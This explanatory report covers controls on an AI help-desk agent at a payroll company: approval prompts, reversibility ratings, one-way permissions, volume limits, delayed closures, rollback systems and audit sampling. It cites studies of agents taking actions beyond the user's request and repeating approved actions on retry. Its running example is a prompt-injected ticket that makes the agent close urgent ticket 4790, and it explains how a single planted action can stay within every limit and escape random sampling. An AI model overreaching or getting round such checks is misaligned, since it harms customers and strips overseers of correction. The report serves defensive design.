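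There are good reasons to ask for approval rarely, but fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these excess actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excess actions they were asked about.

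The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed their decisions. Some approvals may also have been deliberate, since one of the seven actions was a harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. The result is a reason for the payroll company to prohibit whatever the agent never needs to do, and to save the prompts for changes that a person might reasonably approve or reject.

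### Which changes should wait

TrendAI would require human approval only for bulk edits, changes to a database's structure and writes outside the agent's main job. That rule suits its encryption experiment, but the agent could still close ticket 4790 without approval, because the ticket is a single record of the kind it handles every day.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort calls by how far someone could reverse them. The help-desk examples here are illustrations:

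| Level | Suggested rule | Help-desk example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Act alone | Reading a ticket |
| Restorable | Act, then notify | Adding an internal label |
| Compensable | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Charging a fee that the company can refund |
| Hard to recover | Ask every time | Giving a user a new role |
| Irreversible | Never act alone | Sending one customer's data to another |

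Such ratings are hard to get right. When one of the paper's authors reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with AI help, only 75 matched. The scheme alone also doesn't make prompts rare. In a replay of 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, one version would have produced 1,904 approval prompts, or about 1.6 per run. At that rate, 200 tickets a day would produce about 315 prompts.

A lowered priority is particularly hard to rate because its effect depends on when someone corrects it. If someone corrects ticket 4790 at 9:10 on Monday, the customer loses ten minutes. After noon, a two-hour repair can't finish before the bank's 14:00 deadline, so correcting the ticket won't get the salaries paid that day. The company should therefore rate each change by what would happen if nobody noticed it for a while.

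### One-way permissions

A one-way permission lets the agent make a change in the safer direction on its own but requires confirmation for the opposite change. Under the payroll company's existing policy, the agent can raise a ticket's priority on its own but needs confirmation to lower it or close the ticket. A wrongly raised priority might waste ten minutes of an engineer's time, but a wrongly lowered one could delay salaries for three days.

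This rule doesn't restrict a ticket's first priority, because a new ticket has no existing priority to lower. The company could add a question to its web form, such as whether the fault has stopped a payment, and use ordinary code to set a starting priority from the answer. The agent could then only raise it. Some customers would exaggerate to get faster help, and employees would have to lower those priorities by hand.

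An attacker can exploit the same rule by flooding staff with urgent tickets. Handling thirty false outage tickets in one night, at ten minutes each, would take the on-call engineer five hours. The engineer might also start dismissing pages without reading them, much as Anthropic's testers did with prompts, and miss a real emergency.

Once the number of urgent tickets reaches a cap, the system should combine new ones into one page to the engineer that lists them all. The engineer would be woken less often, and no ticket would lose its priority. A cap on how many priorities the agent can raise would help an attacker. If the limit were 20 a night, the attacker could use up all 20 and leave the next real outage at priority 4.

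### Limits per task, per hour and per target

Limits on volume restrict how much damage the agent can do before someone notices. The payroll company might use these:

| Limit | Example | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Per task | One closure per run | A single ticket that tries to close dozens of others |
| Per hour | 40 closures in total | Many planted tickets that each close one |
| Per target | One change of priority per ticket per day | Repeated changes to the same record |

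With a limit of 40 closures an hour, an attack that went unnoticed for eight hours could close at most 320 tickets. Legitimate work would sometimes reach the limit too, for instance when one fault produces 60 duplicate reports. The remaining closures should wait for an employee's approval, since duplicates can safely stay open for a while.

The limits should count changed records as well as calls, because one database command can rewrite every row in a table. They should also count how many times the agent uses each approval. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which agents that retried, delegated or resumed after a crash could carry out a single approved action several times. To prevent this, the software has to store the count somewhere the agent can't alter.

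Limits can apply to refused actions too. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops relying on its automated check and asks the user. A similar rule would alert the payroll company to planted text that repeatedly led the agent to attempt forbidden calls.

However, a limit on the number of closures would not protect ticket 4790, because the attacker needs only one closure and any useful limit has to allow the agent at least one.

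### Changes that stay provisional

A delay gives the person affected a chance to object. When the agent closes ticket 4790, the system could mark it "closing", email the customer who wrote it, and wait two working days before making the closure final. Until then, the ticket would stay in the list of open work with its priority and deadline unchanged. If it were removed from the list immediately, staff might not be paged about the problem, even if the customer objected within an hour.

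With this control, each customer judges only their own ticket and knows whether the problem is solved, so employees don't have to judge 200 closures a day. But silence is weak evidence of consent, because customers miss emails. The delay also doesn't protect against a falsely reassuring summary that customers never see, and it doesn't help with security alerts, where there may be no customer to object.

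*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects of a whole task until it ends. It makes changes in a temporary copy of the system and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. Software then checks all the steps together and either releases everything or discards it. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but together they would leak information derived from the secret.

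In a test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before they took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. Discarding a task's changes took a median of 4.17 milliseconds. Cordon's delay lasts only until the software has finished checking, so a customer has no time to object. Cordon can't recall a message after releasing it.

### Restoring records and compensating for changes

Work on undo in systems operations is older than language models. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) cites Brown and Patterson's *Undo for Operators* (2003), a paper on building an undoable email store. When exact restoration is impossible, a program can issue a compensating action, which offsets the earlier action as a refund offsets a charge. *POLAR* (2026) links the use of compensating actions in agent systems to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. The agent system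 SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the workflow fails.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone recorded the complete earlier state.
- Whoever made the change can write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

The payroll company could often meet the first two, but the third fails as soon as a customer reads an email. These are typical changes and what the company could do about them:

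| Wrong change | Restore | Compensate | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 4790 closed | Reopen it | Put an engineer on it at once | Late salaries, if the deadline has passed |
| Fraud complaints sent to an abandoned queue | Restore the routing rule | Move the waiting complaints and phone those customers | Payments that have already gone to thieves |
| Customers' email addresses encrypted | Restore them from a backup | Resend the emails that bounced | Hours in which customers could not log in |
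| One customer's data emailed to another | Nothing | Apologise and ask for deletion | The recipient may have read or copied it |

Restoring an old copy can also destroy legitimate work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed it. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the later work in all eight tests. Another method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. It kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they overlapped.

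The payroll company should therefore reverse the one bad routing rule instead of restoring all its rules from last month's backup. It can also make the reversal conditional:

```sql
UPDATE routing_rules
SET queue = 'fraud'
WHERE rule = 'bank-details' AND queue = 'old-queue';
```

If an employee has already sent these complaints to a third queue, the command matches nothing and leaves the employee's choice alone.

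### Agents that can roll back their own changes

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair cloud services and undo repairs that make things worse. STRATUS refuses any action that it can't undo, or replaces it with one that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup area instead of deleting it. Each attempted repair may contain at most 20 commands. The system measures the severity of the fault before and after as

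*μ* = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

where the weights *w* are positive. If *μ* has risen or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

STRATUS, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3, repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. It could retry safely because it could undo failed attempts. But its safety guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, whereas customers and employees edit a help desk's records all day.

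The severity score is also a poor model for triage, because closing a real alert lowers the number of alerts and can therefore look like an improvement under this formula. The payroll company would have the same problem if it judged its agent by the number of open tickets, since closing ticket 4790 would count as progress.

Recovery can fail even without an attacker. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office systems, including ticketing, in cases where a change succeeded but the confirmation was lost. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. Among the tasks they could normally do, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of trials. Agents that just tried again repeated the change in 53.3% of trials, which could charge a customer twice. The main test used two small open models, but tests with commercial models showed a similar gap.

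Text from a task that the company has undone may also still influence the agent. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the server running the model kept some of the model's internal working state after a rollback. This changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the model's input. Rebuilding that state fixed every case. The payroll company can reduce this risk by starting a fresh session after it reverses an attack.

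*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back changes. Even a perfect undo function helps only after somebody notices the mistake.

### What a sample can find

The formula for repeated attacks also gives the chance that a random sample of closures contains at least one error. If a fraction *f* of closures is wrong and a supervisor reads *s* of them, that chance is about

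1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ.

Suppose the agent closes 10,000 tickets over 50 working days and the supervisor reads 300 of them, or six a day. If 1% of closures are wrong, the supervisor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one closure in 10,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 3% (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰). The supervisor would have to read about 9,500 of the 10,000 tickets to have a 95% chance of finding that one.

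These figures hold only if the supervisor recognises every error. A supervisor who recognised only half of them would have a 78% chance of finding a 1% error rate, not 95%.

Choosing the sample more carefully helps a lot. If 100 of the 10,000 closures came from runs started by another customer's ticket, the supervisor could read all 100, including the closure of ticket 4790, in less time than a random 300. The supervisor would still need to read them daily, because finding the closure a month later would be too late for salaries to be paid on time.

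Random samples, volume limits and reversal therefore suit routine errors, which recur often enough to show up in a sample and usually do limited harm before someone corrects them. An attacker who needs only one ticket closed can avoid being sampled and stay within every limit. The company needs to guard against that attacker with controls that apply to every ticket of the relevant kind, such as requiring an employee to confirm before an urgent ticket closes and notifying the customer who wrote it.
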